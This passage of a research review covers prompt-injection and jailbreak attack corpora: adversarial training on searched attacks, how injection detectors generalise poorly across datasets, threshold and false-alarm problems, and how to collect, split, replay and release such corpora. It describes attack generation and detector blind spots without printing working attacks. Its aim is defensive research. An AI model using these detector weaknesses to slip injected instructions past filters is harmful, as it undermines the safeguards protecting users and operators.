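*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to *Beat the AI*, because the researchers searched for harder attacks against one model and then reused them to train another. They started with 19,157 training examples and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. For each example, an attacking LLM made up to 240 attempts against the current version of Llama, and the researchers trained Llama on the best attempt. They then used the same attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from a different company, without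 any new search.

They then attacked both models with three adaptive methods that had played no part in the training. The table shows the average attack success rate:

| Model | No defense | Meta SecAlign's method | *SecPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 99.6% | 89.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (receiver) | 99.4% | 92.6% | 9.2% |

Training on the stored attacks protected Qwen about as well as the search had protected Llama, and Qwen's average score on six tests of ordinary ability stayed at about 89%. The protection also extended to agent tasks, which the training examples did not include. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per case, the attack success rate was 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign's method.

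Some of this improvement comes from *SecPO*'s change to the training objective rather than from the attacks. The older objective keeps the model close to the undefended model's behavior on attacked text, which is the behavior that needs to change. The new one keeps it close to the undefended model's behavior on the same text without the attack. The harder attacks clearly helped, but how much is uncertain. Chen and colleagues estimate that training on them reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the test, and that the new objective reduced the rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

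The study also has no equivalent of the bottom row in RoBERTa's table, since nobody searched for attacks against Qwen itself. The results therefore don't measure how much protection Qwen lost by learning from another model's attacks, but with success rates already near 9%, the loss can't have been very large. Llama also changed throughout the search, so the stored attacks came from many versions of it, much as in the study of 20 rounds.

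### Many attacks, few strategies

A large number of attacks doesn't guarantee variety. He et al. (June 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on stored templates and on attacks that an automated attacker had learned to write against it. The attacker was rewarded only for success, which gave it little incentive to vary attacks that already worked, and its attacks became concentrated on two templates. After training, the success rate for one family of attacks that the model hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

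He and colleagues conclude that adversarial training remains brittle when its examples cover few strategies, but in their results it helped on average. The success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% across all the unseen stored attacks, and from 57.5% to 40% for one adaptive method. The training still left gaps that the average doesn't show.

As a remedy, they gave the attacker an extra reward for strategies its earlier attacks hadn't covered. In each of five phases, they trained a fresh defender on the new attacks and tested it on another unseen family. From the first phase to the last, the success rate fell from 50% to 20% with the extra reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two runs started 30 points apart and finished within 5 points of each other.

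Some protection carries over between strategies. *ToolHazard* (2026) reports that training an agent on three attack strategies reduced the success rate of three others from 37.2% to 26.9%, close to the result of training on all six. *TRACER* (2026) describes a defense that also resists new paraphrases of its training attacks, so it hadn't simply memorized their wording. But the training and test attacks came from the same broad families, and its developers claim protection only against known or closely related attacks.

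The training method can matter as much as the training data. When He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to reason about whether its next step served the user's task, the success rate of stored attacks it had not seen in training fell from 19.6% to 4.2%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two training methods on the same 500 simple injections and 500 harmless prompts. One teaches the model to give the same output with and without the injection. The other trains its internal activations to match in both cases just before it starts to answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one set of stored attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after output matching and 29.6% after activation matching. Activation matching worked better against an adaptive attacker trained on the defended model, which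 succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 57.4% after output matching. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither method withstood the adaptive attacker, although both had cut the success rate of stored attacks to almost zero. Training data that protects one model well may therefore do little for another, even with the same method.

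## Do detectors trained on many corpora learn the attacks or the corpora?

Training a detector on many corpora exposes it to attacks on many defenders, so it should depend less on the peculiarities of any one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defenses against them, pools 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with about 1.09 million harmless prompts from 14 sources. But a detector trained on such a pool can also learn what each source looks like and whether that source usually contains attacks.

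### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation can't show whether a detector has learned the attacks or the corpora. It splits the pooled data at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both the training and the test data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats for each dataset.

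Fomin ran both tests on a pool of 18 datasets, in which 47% of the prompts are malicious. The detector was a simple probe of an LLM's internal activations, much like TaskTracker. Fomin works for the security vendor Zenity and reports that this kind of detector beats other companies' products on several types of attack. However, the main result does little to promote the method, and the code is public.

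The table compares the two tests by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| LLM that the detector reads | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

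On Llama, the chance of ranking an attack below a harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Some of this increase may come from how Fomin computed the AUC. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the AUC compares the pooled scores even if some classifiers tend to give higher scores than others. But ranking also failed within single datasets. The AUC was 0.994 on one left-out dataset and only 0.655 on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code.

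Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a direct comparison on Llama:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password game) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
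| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset (mixed attacks) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so gaps of a few points mean little, but sampling differences probably don't explain the larger gaps. For Mosscap, for example, where accuracy equals recall, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to about 21%.

Recall on the left-out LLMail-Inject emails was 71.4%, but it ranged from 24% to 84% depending on which layer of Llama and which position in the text the detector read. On left-out attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions planted in the output of software tools, recall was 98.9% with Llama but 0% with the smallest Qwen model. A detector's average over many left-out datasets is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the next one.

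### How a dataset gives away the label

After Fomin merged a small Gandalf set into Mosscap, six of the remaining 17 datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. In these eleven, which make up 61% of the pool, a detector can get the label right just by recognizing the dataset. For example, all the Mosscap prompts share one system prompt and count as attacks, so a detector can flag anything with that system prompt without checking whether the player is trying to get the password.

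A program that recognized each dataset perfectly and always assigned that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of the pool, by Fomin's counts. It would do so without checking for attacks, so it would have no way to classify examples from a new dataset.

The datasets are easy to recognize. Fomin trained a classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which translates an LLM's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Guesses based on the raw activations, which the main detector used, were right 89.1% of the time.

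This shows that the shortcut is available, but not how much the detector relies on it. Half of the jayavibhav prompts are attacks, so knowing that a prompt comes from jayavibhav does not help predict its label, yet this dataset has the largest gap in the table. The detector may have learned a difference between attacks and harmless prompts that holds only within that dataset, such as a template that its attacks share.

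Fomin also looked for individual features that act as shortcuts. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in the sparse-autoencoder version of the detector, 14 lost more than half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry similar information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

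### Seven corrections that didn't close the gap

Machine learning researchers have standard methods for making a classifier ignore where its data came from. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Correction | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't guess the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 points |
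| Give each dataset equal total weight | −1.0 points |
| Reduce the weight of large datasets more mildly | −0.5 points |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0 to −0.1 points |
| Remove 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

Accuracy on left-out datasets was 81.8% for Llama before any correction, which left plenty of room for improvement. Fomin didn't tune the methods exhaustively, so other settings might work better.

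The second correction in the table suggests why this is difficult. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify datasets must also carry information about attacks. This makes sense for a corpus like Mosscap, where requests for a password both distinguish it from the other datasets and make its prompts attacks. Removing everything typical of Mosscap would also remove some of the evidence the detector needs. The effects also differed greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail-Inject and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

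### Adding a corpus can hurt

Training on more data doesn't always help, even when the added attacks seem relevant. In another test, Fomin left out one whole category of attack at a time. Recall on LLMail-Inject rose by about 10 points when training also excluded BIPIA and InjecAgent, the two other datasets of indirect attacks.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a corpus's composition more directly, using MTK, a jailbreak detector that compares each prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples, half harmful and half harmless. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts in the style of one jailbreak family, then reset the threshold to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

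With Llama-3, recall on the chosen family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control changed almost nothing. With Mistral, another LLM, the same replacement lowered recall on the chosen family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall on the other eleven from 47.2% to 9.5%. The control accounts for only a small part of that loss.

MTK depends on its stored examples more directly than an ordinary trained classifier does, so the effect may be unusually large. Still, a team that adds a corpus to fix one weakness needs to retest everything else.

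### Defender, goal, format and authors change together

Leaving out Mosscap removes the pool's only password-extraction attacks. It also removes a distinctive system prompt, the habits of players at a hacker conference, and attacks written against Mosscap's defenses. Any of these could explain the 20-point drop in accuracy. LLMail-Inject also differs from the rest of the pool in its defenses, goal, email format and participants. The leave-one-dataset-out gap therefore does not measure defender-specific bias.

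A large gap can appear even when a dataset has no source defender. The Enron emails contain no attacks, so nobody wrote them to get past a filter, yet the detector's false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when they were left out of training. That gap of nearly 17 points is not much smaller than Mosscap's. The rate likely rose because most of the emails left in the training pool carried attacks, so the detector learned to associate email itself with attacks.

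*Passing the Test You Trained On* separates the text of an attack from the format around it. The training data of the detector PIGuard included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. The study placed all 62 in the output of simulated shopping tools, a format that was new to PIGuard. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. It showed no advantage from having seen the attack text, though a comparison with only nine unfamiliar instructions could have missed a modest benefit.

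PIGuard did far better on a format it had been trained on. Its training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, and it caught 95% of the BIPIA attacks that weren't in that data. Format seems to matter a great deal, so it is risky to attribute a gap between two corpora to the defenders their attacks were gathered against.

An experiment that isolates the source defender would keep everything else fixed. Gandalf's randomized trial comes close, because it assigned players to defenses by chance. An analyst could proceed as follows:

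1. Choose one LLM and one application, and use only the first middle level that each player met. The goal, the format and the pool of players are then the same for every defense.
2. Divide the players into a training group and a test group, so that nobody's rewordings appear in both.
3. Train one detector on attacks against the word check and another on the same number of attacks against the strict prompt. Give both the same harmless messages.
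4. Set each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate set of harmless messages.
5. Test both detectors on the test group's attacks against the word check, then on their attacks against the strict prompt.

Let R(i→j) be the recall of a detector trained on attacks against defense i and tested on attacks against defense j. The cost of training on the wrong defense is:

cost = R(j→j) − R(i→j)

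Both terms use the same test attacks, so the comparison holds even though some defenses attract harder attacks than others. If a detector trained on attacks against the word check catches 90% of the test attacks against the word check, and one trained on attacks against the strict prompt catches 84%, the 6-point difference comes from the choice of source defender.

The analyst could then repeat the procedure with the defense fixed and the application changed, and again with players recruited differently. If changing the application lowered the detector's score by 15 points, format and task would matter more than the defender. Changing two things at once would show whether their effects add up. The results would apply to password games, and defenders that differ from one another more than Gandalf's do might produce a larger effect.

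### A threshold that doesn't travel

AUC measures how well a detector ranks prompts, but an operator has to choose a threshold. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the left-out dataset. An operator can't choose the best threshold for each dataset without knowing what the attacks or harmless traffic will look like. *Gate AI* (2026) addresses this problem by applying a single threshold to all 16 of its benchmarks, whereas many evaluations tune a separate threshold for each.

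Tehabsim and colleagues tested how MTK performs when the harmless traffic changes. They set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the LLM. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead corrected the false-alarm rate but lowered recall. With Llama-2, average recall across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

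A high AUC can hide such losses. For one attack family on Llama-2, the AUC was 0.94, but MTK caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were so close together that a small change in the threshold made this difference.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the best detector also depends on the test data. They trained several detectors on a mix of three datasets, fixed the thresholds, and tested the detectors on three mixes from other datasets. A different detector had the best average F1 on each test mix. On the mix whose harmless prompts contained words typical of attacks, a simple model that counts words and word pairs did best. Its AUC was 0.92, but it caught only 23% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The training set had 694 prompts, which may have put the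 larger models at a disadvantage.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, took three released detectors and set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset dataset. The table shows how often the same thresholds flagged other harmless text:

| Detector | deepset prompts | Emails and tables from BIPIA | Prompts with words typical of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 1% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
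| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 1% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

The small Prompt Guard raised the fewest false alarms, but it missed at least 90% of the attacks planted in those emails and tables.

Biswas also asks whether a detector's score can be trusted as a probability. A detector is well calibrated if, among prompts that score 0.2, about 20% are attacks. The usual calibration error averages the gap between the scores and the actual share of attacks over all prompts. For the large Prompt Guard, this error was only 0.06 on a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless texts. On the attacks alone, it was 0.91, which means that they received an average score of about 0.09. These large errors hardly affected the overall figure because attacks made up just 7% of the test.

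Biswas's main finding is that these detectors rate the attacks they miss as, on average, at least 99% likely to be safe. Much of this follows from the thresholds, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average had to be at least 97%. The low scores the detectors gave to attacks in general are better evidence of poor calibration.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

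False alarms are especially common on harmless text about security or prompts. *PIDS-Bench* selected 872 such prompts by topic from public datasets. Its best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of these prompts. The 31% figure is not an estimate for everyday traffic, where such topics are rarer.

None of the three detectors the researchers trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. The best detector gave many of its false alarms scores above 0.9, so a threshold high enough to let them through would also have let many attacks through. Rescaling the scores to calibrate them better couldn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

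The researchers then added 419 harmless prompts that look like attacks to the training data. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on 600 similar handwritten prompts, but stayed at 31% on the 872 prompts from public datasets. The detector had learned to accept one collection of harmless lookalikes, much as a detector can learn to recognize one corpus of attacks.

A prompt's form and source both seem to affect whether the detector flags it. It flagged 59% of the public prompts that were phrased like instructions to a model, such as requests to play a role, and 25% of the rest. Source still had an effect after accounting for form, though a smaller one.

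Even a low false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. On ordinary test data, the best detector flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts. But *PIDS-Bench* estimates that if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, 7% of the prompts this detector flagged would be attacks.

For a team choosing a detector, false alarms seem easier to predict than missed attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared 15 detectors on harmless tool outputs from two simulated agent environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. False positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%, but the detectors ranked similarly in both environments, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For recall at a 1% false positive rate, the correlation was only 0.28.

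However, false alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict those on tool outputs. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages, but 30% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench. In AgentDojo, these false alarms would have interrupted 69% of tasks even if nobody had attacked the agent.

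## How should such a corpus be collected, tested and reported?

A team that is still planning its corpus can prevent some defender-specific bias and measure much of the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose several source defenders that work in different ways.
2. Assign each attacker to one of them at random.
3. Keep verified attacks that a defender caught as well as those that got through.
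4. Record the defender's version, the author, the time and the feedback the author received.
5. Split training and test data by author and by source defender.

Gandalf's randomized trial is a good model for assigning attackers, and LLMail-Inject is a good model for keeping records.

### Several defenders, one per attacker

If all the attacks are collected against one defender, nobody can tell which of their features are due to that defender. Using several defenders makes a comparison possible and makes the corpus depend less on any one defender's weaknesses. *Dynabench* recommends collecting against the best available models, preferably ones with a wide range of expertise. For filters, a text classifier, an activation probe and an LLM judge would be better than three classifiers built on the same public model, which may all miss the same attacks.

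The drawback is that each defender receives fewer attacks. A miss rate of 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points when measured on 900 independent attacks, but 2.6 points when measured on 300.

If attackers aren't randomly assigned to defenders, the most skilled may choose the hardest one, and its corpus would then differ from the others partly because different people wrote it. But controlled collection is expensive. The randomized experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, in which 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, took seven months and cost about $50,000. Attackers may also quit, especially if they face a strong defender, so organizers should report how many dropped out of each group.

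A contest can get part of the benefit without restricting anyone to one target. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of invented names, listed alphabetically. The first model on the list was the default, so participants effectively started with a random one. Most models drew 130 to 160 participants. But participants could switch models and reuse attacks, so an attack's source defender is uncertain.

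A team can instead combine the defenders. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* suggests using a diverse group of models for adversarial filtering, so that no single model is at a large disadvantage. This requires more computing, and the filtering would still favor examples with disputed labels.

Combining defenses has another drawback when people write the attacks, because few attacks get through. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that four detectors together caught 99.8% of the phase 1 attacks that had triggered the email tool. In phase 2, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini behind the full set of defenses. The four detectors together also flagged 10% of 1,000 real office emails, compared with at most 5.7% for any single detector.

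A combination of filters is still a single source defender, though a stronger one. Collecting a separate corpus against each filter is more flexible, because a team can later replay the attacks through any combination. A team that plans to deploy a combination can add it as another source defender.

### Verifying the attacks that failed

If collectors keep the attacks that a filter caught, the corpus won't consist entirely of one defender's misses. However, they then have to check that each caught message really was an attack. In LLMail-Inject, the organizers let the assistant process emails that a detector had flagged, and counted an email as an attack if the assistant then called its email tool. This check requires an extra model run for every blocked message. Outside a simulation, it also requires an isolated copy of the product, where a successful attack does no damage.

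The check is also biased, because it leaves out attacks that failed against the assistant's LLM, which is in effect a second source defender. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore had an LLM label the remaining prompts. In phase 1, it labeled 104,583 as attacks, 9,452 as not attacks and 23,911, about one in six, as unclear. The researchers checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 198.

Some contests don't judge every attempt. Participants in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. Somebody would have to judge the other three quarters before using them as failed attacks.

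### What to record

The defender's version matters because an update creates a new source defender. An author identifier, which can be a random number, lets later users keep one person's rewordings together. With the time of each attempt and the feedback it received, they can also work out what each author could have learned from earlier attempts.

Storing these fields is easy but can threaten privacy, since many prompts from one person may reveal who that person is. Pfister and colleagues ran a personal-information detector over the Gandalf prompts and removed those it flagged.

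A version number is also of little use if nobody else can run that version. Abdelnabi and colleagues couldn't release Microsoft's text classifier, but they published its output for every submission. Others can use this to recompute the classifier's recall on any part of the corpus, but they can't test it on new attacks.

Author identifiers also make it possible to calculate a success rate per team:

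team success rate = teams that beat the defender / teams that tried

If nine teams succeed on their first attempt and a tenth fails 991 times, the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is 0.9%, but 90% of teams succeed. In one LLMail-Inject scenario with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 53% Spotlighting, 44% TaskTracker, 32% the LLM judge and 17% all the defenses combined. Yet fewer than 1% of all phase 1 submissions succeeded.

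The team success rate still depends on who takes part. If weaker teams avoid a hard defender, that defender will look easier to beat than it is. For the number of attempts, a median would describe the typical team better than an average. Successful teams averaged 89 attempts before they beat the text classifier, but the standard deviation was 426, so a few teams had a large influence on the average.

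### Blocking repeats

Organizers who run several rounds can block repeats of earlier attacks, as LLMail-Inject did in phase 2. The organizers used a program to paraphrase each sentence on the blocklist, then measured how far each paraphrase was from the original in an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning. The largest distance became the threshold for that sentence, and the system was meant to block any new sentence that came closer. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee covers only paraphrases from the same program, not those of an attacker who rewords sentences in other ways.

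Blocking repeated attacks should make a corpus more varied, but the blocklist becomes part of the source defender because attackers adapt to it too. Organizers should record its decisions separately from the filter's. Otherwise, a repeat that the filter would have missed may be counted as one it caught. Removing near-duplicates after collection avoids this problem but gives attackers no reason to try something new.

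### Splitting by author and source defender

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, showed why a test set needs different authors from the training set. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and a BERT model recognized that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. They then tested BERT on questions from each of five groups of authors, after training it only on other people's questions, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with random splits. On two other datasets, accuracy fell in about half of such tests.

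Splitting by author isn't enough if the same text appears more than once, for example because a team replayed it on several defenders. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of programs that judge whether a model's answer is harmful, put the same questions to 16 models and kept all the answers to each question in the same part of the data. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models that game their tasks, likewise keeps identical prompts together. *PIDS-Bench* also groups examples that come from the same seed, which catches variants that an exact comparison would miss.

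To test a detector on attacks gathered against a new defender, a team can hold out all attacks on defender B, plus all attacks by some of the people who attacked the other defenders. Recall on the second set measures how well the detector handles new attackers of familiar defenders. If recall is lower on the attacks against B, they may differ more from the training attacks, or they may be harder to detect.

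To separate these two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one author's test examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. On two datasets, accuracy on the author's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so those examples had been unfamiliar rather than hard. On the third, accuracy barely changed. A team could do the same with attacks on B, as long as different people wrote the attacks it adds to the training data and the attacks it tests on.

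Strict splits leave less training data. If three source defenders each contributed the same number of attacks, holding out one defender and a fifth of the remaining authors leaves 53% of the attacks for training. Even less would remain if people attacked several defenders, which is another reason to assign each person to one. The team should also train each detector several times. In *PIDS-Bench*, the best threshold for one detector ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs.

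### Measuring the bias by replay

A team can measure defender-specific bias by replaying every corpus on every defender, including its source. In this invented example, attackers were randomly assigned to defender A, B or C, and each corpus is a random sample of their verified attacks, whether or not the defender caught them. The table shows the miss rates:

| Corpus gathered against | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by C |
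|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 65% | 35% |
| C | 40% | 35% | 85% |

B misses 65% of the attacks in its own corpus, about twice as many as A or C, but it misses the fewest in each of the other two corpora. A team that had only corpus B would reject B, even though it does best on attacks aimed at other defenders.

Let m(i, j) be the miss rate of defender j on corpus i. Assume that it is the sum of the corpus's general difficulty h(i), the defender's general weakness w(j) and, only when i and j are the same, an extra difficulty s for the source defender:

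m(i, j) = h(i) + w(j) + s if i = j; otherwise m(i, j) = h(i) + w(j)

For any two defenders, adding the two own-corpus rates and subtracting the two cross rates cancels everything except 2s. For A and B, this gives:

s = ½ × [m(A, A) + m(B, B) − m(A, B) − m(B, A)]

- A and B: ½ × (60 + 65 − 15 − 30) = 40 points
- A and C: ½ × (60 + 85 − 25 − 40) = 40 points
- B and C: ½ × (65 + 85 − 35 − 35) = 40 points

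Subtracting 40 points from each defender's rate on its own corpus leaves B's rate 5 points below A's and 10 points below C's on every corpus.

Leaving out each defender's own corpus can still rank defenders in the wrong order. Defender A misses an average of 35% of attacks on the other two corpora and defender C misses 30%, so C looks better. But A's average includes corpus C, the hardest, while C's includes corpus A, the easiest. On corpus B, which was gathered against neither, A misses 30% and C misses 35%. The safest comparison of two defenders therefore uses only corpora gathered against neither.

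The calculation assumes that a harder corpus raises every defender's miss rate by the same number of points. With three defenders, the cross rates allow one check of this assumption, which is impossible with only two. The rates for corpus A on defender B, B on C and C on A add up to 15 + 35 + 40 = 90. The other three cross rates also add up to 25 + 35 + 30 = 90, as the assumption requires. If the totals in real data differed by more than chance would explain, some pairs of defenders would probably share more weaknesses than others, and a single value of s would be misleading.

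The assumption also fails near 0% and 100%, since a defender that already misses 90% of attacks can't miss 40 percentage points more. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of percentages avoids this. In the example, a defender's odds of missing an attack are about six times as high when the attack comes from its own corpus.

The method doesn't work if the collectors kept only successful attacks, because each defender then misses 100% of its own corpus. Suppose attackers don't adapt, and A and B each miss 30% of attacks, independently of each other. The true value of s is then zero, but the formula gives ½ × (100 + 100 − 30 − 30) = 70 points.

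Data from Kaushik and colleagues show a smaller version of this effect. BERT did no worse than RoBERTa on the sampled attempts to fool BERT. It did worse only on the successful attempts, where its score was zero by definition.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* includes a replay table covering many of the contest's models. Attacks generally worked best on the models they had originally beaten. But because the table includes only successful attacks, it can't show how much of this advantage comes from adaptation.

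### Testing with new attackers

B's low miss rates on the other two corpora don't predict how it would do against people who target it. Its 65% miss rate on its own corpus is a better guide, provided the attackers faced the version the team plans to use. If the defender being tested wasn't one of those the attacks were collected against, the team needs new attackers who can see the results of their attempts and revise them, and it should report how many attempts they had.

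A stored corpus can give adaptive attackers a starting point. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on families of techniques from LLMail-Inject. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 received no feedback and made no revisions, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

Repeating a contest keeps the attacks current. Dziemian and colleagues planned to run theirs every quarter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, followed by April, June, July and August. Each round costs money, and the one Dziemian and colleagues describe had a prize pool of $40,000. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the scenarios and models change, so it would help to keep one old model and a few old scenarios in every round.

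### Open or closed release

Open release lets outsiders check the labels, build the replay table and train better defenses. It also gives attackers working examples, and later defenders may train on the test. Organizers have handled this in different ways:

| Corpus | Release |
|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | All submissions, under a license that allows almost any use |
| Gandalf's randomized trial | Public data, under a license that forbids attacking systems without their owners' consent |
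| Dziemian and colleagues' contest | Public test environment and 95 attacks; each participating lab receives attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones; UK and US government institutes receive everything |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Private leaderboard, meant to limit misuse and overfitting |

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the benefits of releasing LLMail-Inject outweigh the risks because its attacks have a narrow goal in a simulated email program. That is reasonable, although their replays show that some of the attacks also work on newer models and other tasks. The case for open release is weaker when attacks work on products in use and cause real damage. A license like Gandalf's clarifies how the data may be used, but it won't stop criminals from misusing it.

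If the data are closed and each lab sees only attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, outsiders can't measure how attacks differ between labs' models. They also have to trust the organizer's scores, which is awkward if the organizer sells a competing filter.

For most corpora, a sensible compromise is to publish the training part and keep a test part private, with different authors in each. The organizers can publish a checksum for the private part, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *PIDS-Bench* publishes checksums for its public splits. The organizers should also limit how often a team may submit, since a team can learn about the test from repeated scores.

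Encryption is another option for sensitive examples. *RH-Detect* encrypts the 1,473 responses it distributes to limit their exposure. This should help prevent developers from training on them by accident, but not from doing so deliberately.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an attack corpus should state:

- the exact version, settings and dates of each source defender, and how attackers came to face it
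- the attackers' goal, rewards, feedback and number of attempts
- the numbers of authors, attempts, verified attacks caught and verified attacks missed, for each defender
- how the collectors verified attacks, and how often people agreed with automatic labels
- the rules for removing duplicates and splitting the data
- the full replay table, with each defender's false positive rate on named harmless text
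- success rates per attempt and per author
- when each part became public, and which of the tested defenders trained on it

### When the metadata are missing

A user of an existing corpus should look for the original release, since pooled versions often drop the level, the author or the defense. If the original release doesn't help, some checks need only the text. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) compares each source of attacks with all the others combined. It admits a source only if at most 5% of it overlaps with the others in 13-word sequences and at most 5% consists of near-duplicates in meaning. Within a single corpus, grouping similar attacks and keeping each group on one side of the split is a rough substitute for splitting by author.

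The text alone won't reliably identify the source defender, but replaying the attacks against several filters may help. If one filter does about as well as its rivals on several other corpora but far worse on this one, it may be the source defender or share a base model with it. The comparison needs at least one other corpus with a different source defender, because results on a single corpus can't distinguish bias from a filter's general weakness.

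The user should also read a sample of the attacks that each filter missed, since some may be harmless messages mislabeled as attacks. If the corpus contains only successful attacks, the user should exclude from the ranking any filter that might be the source defender or closely related to it.
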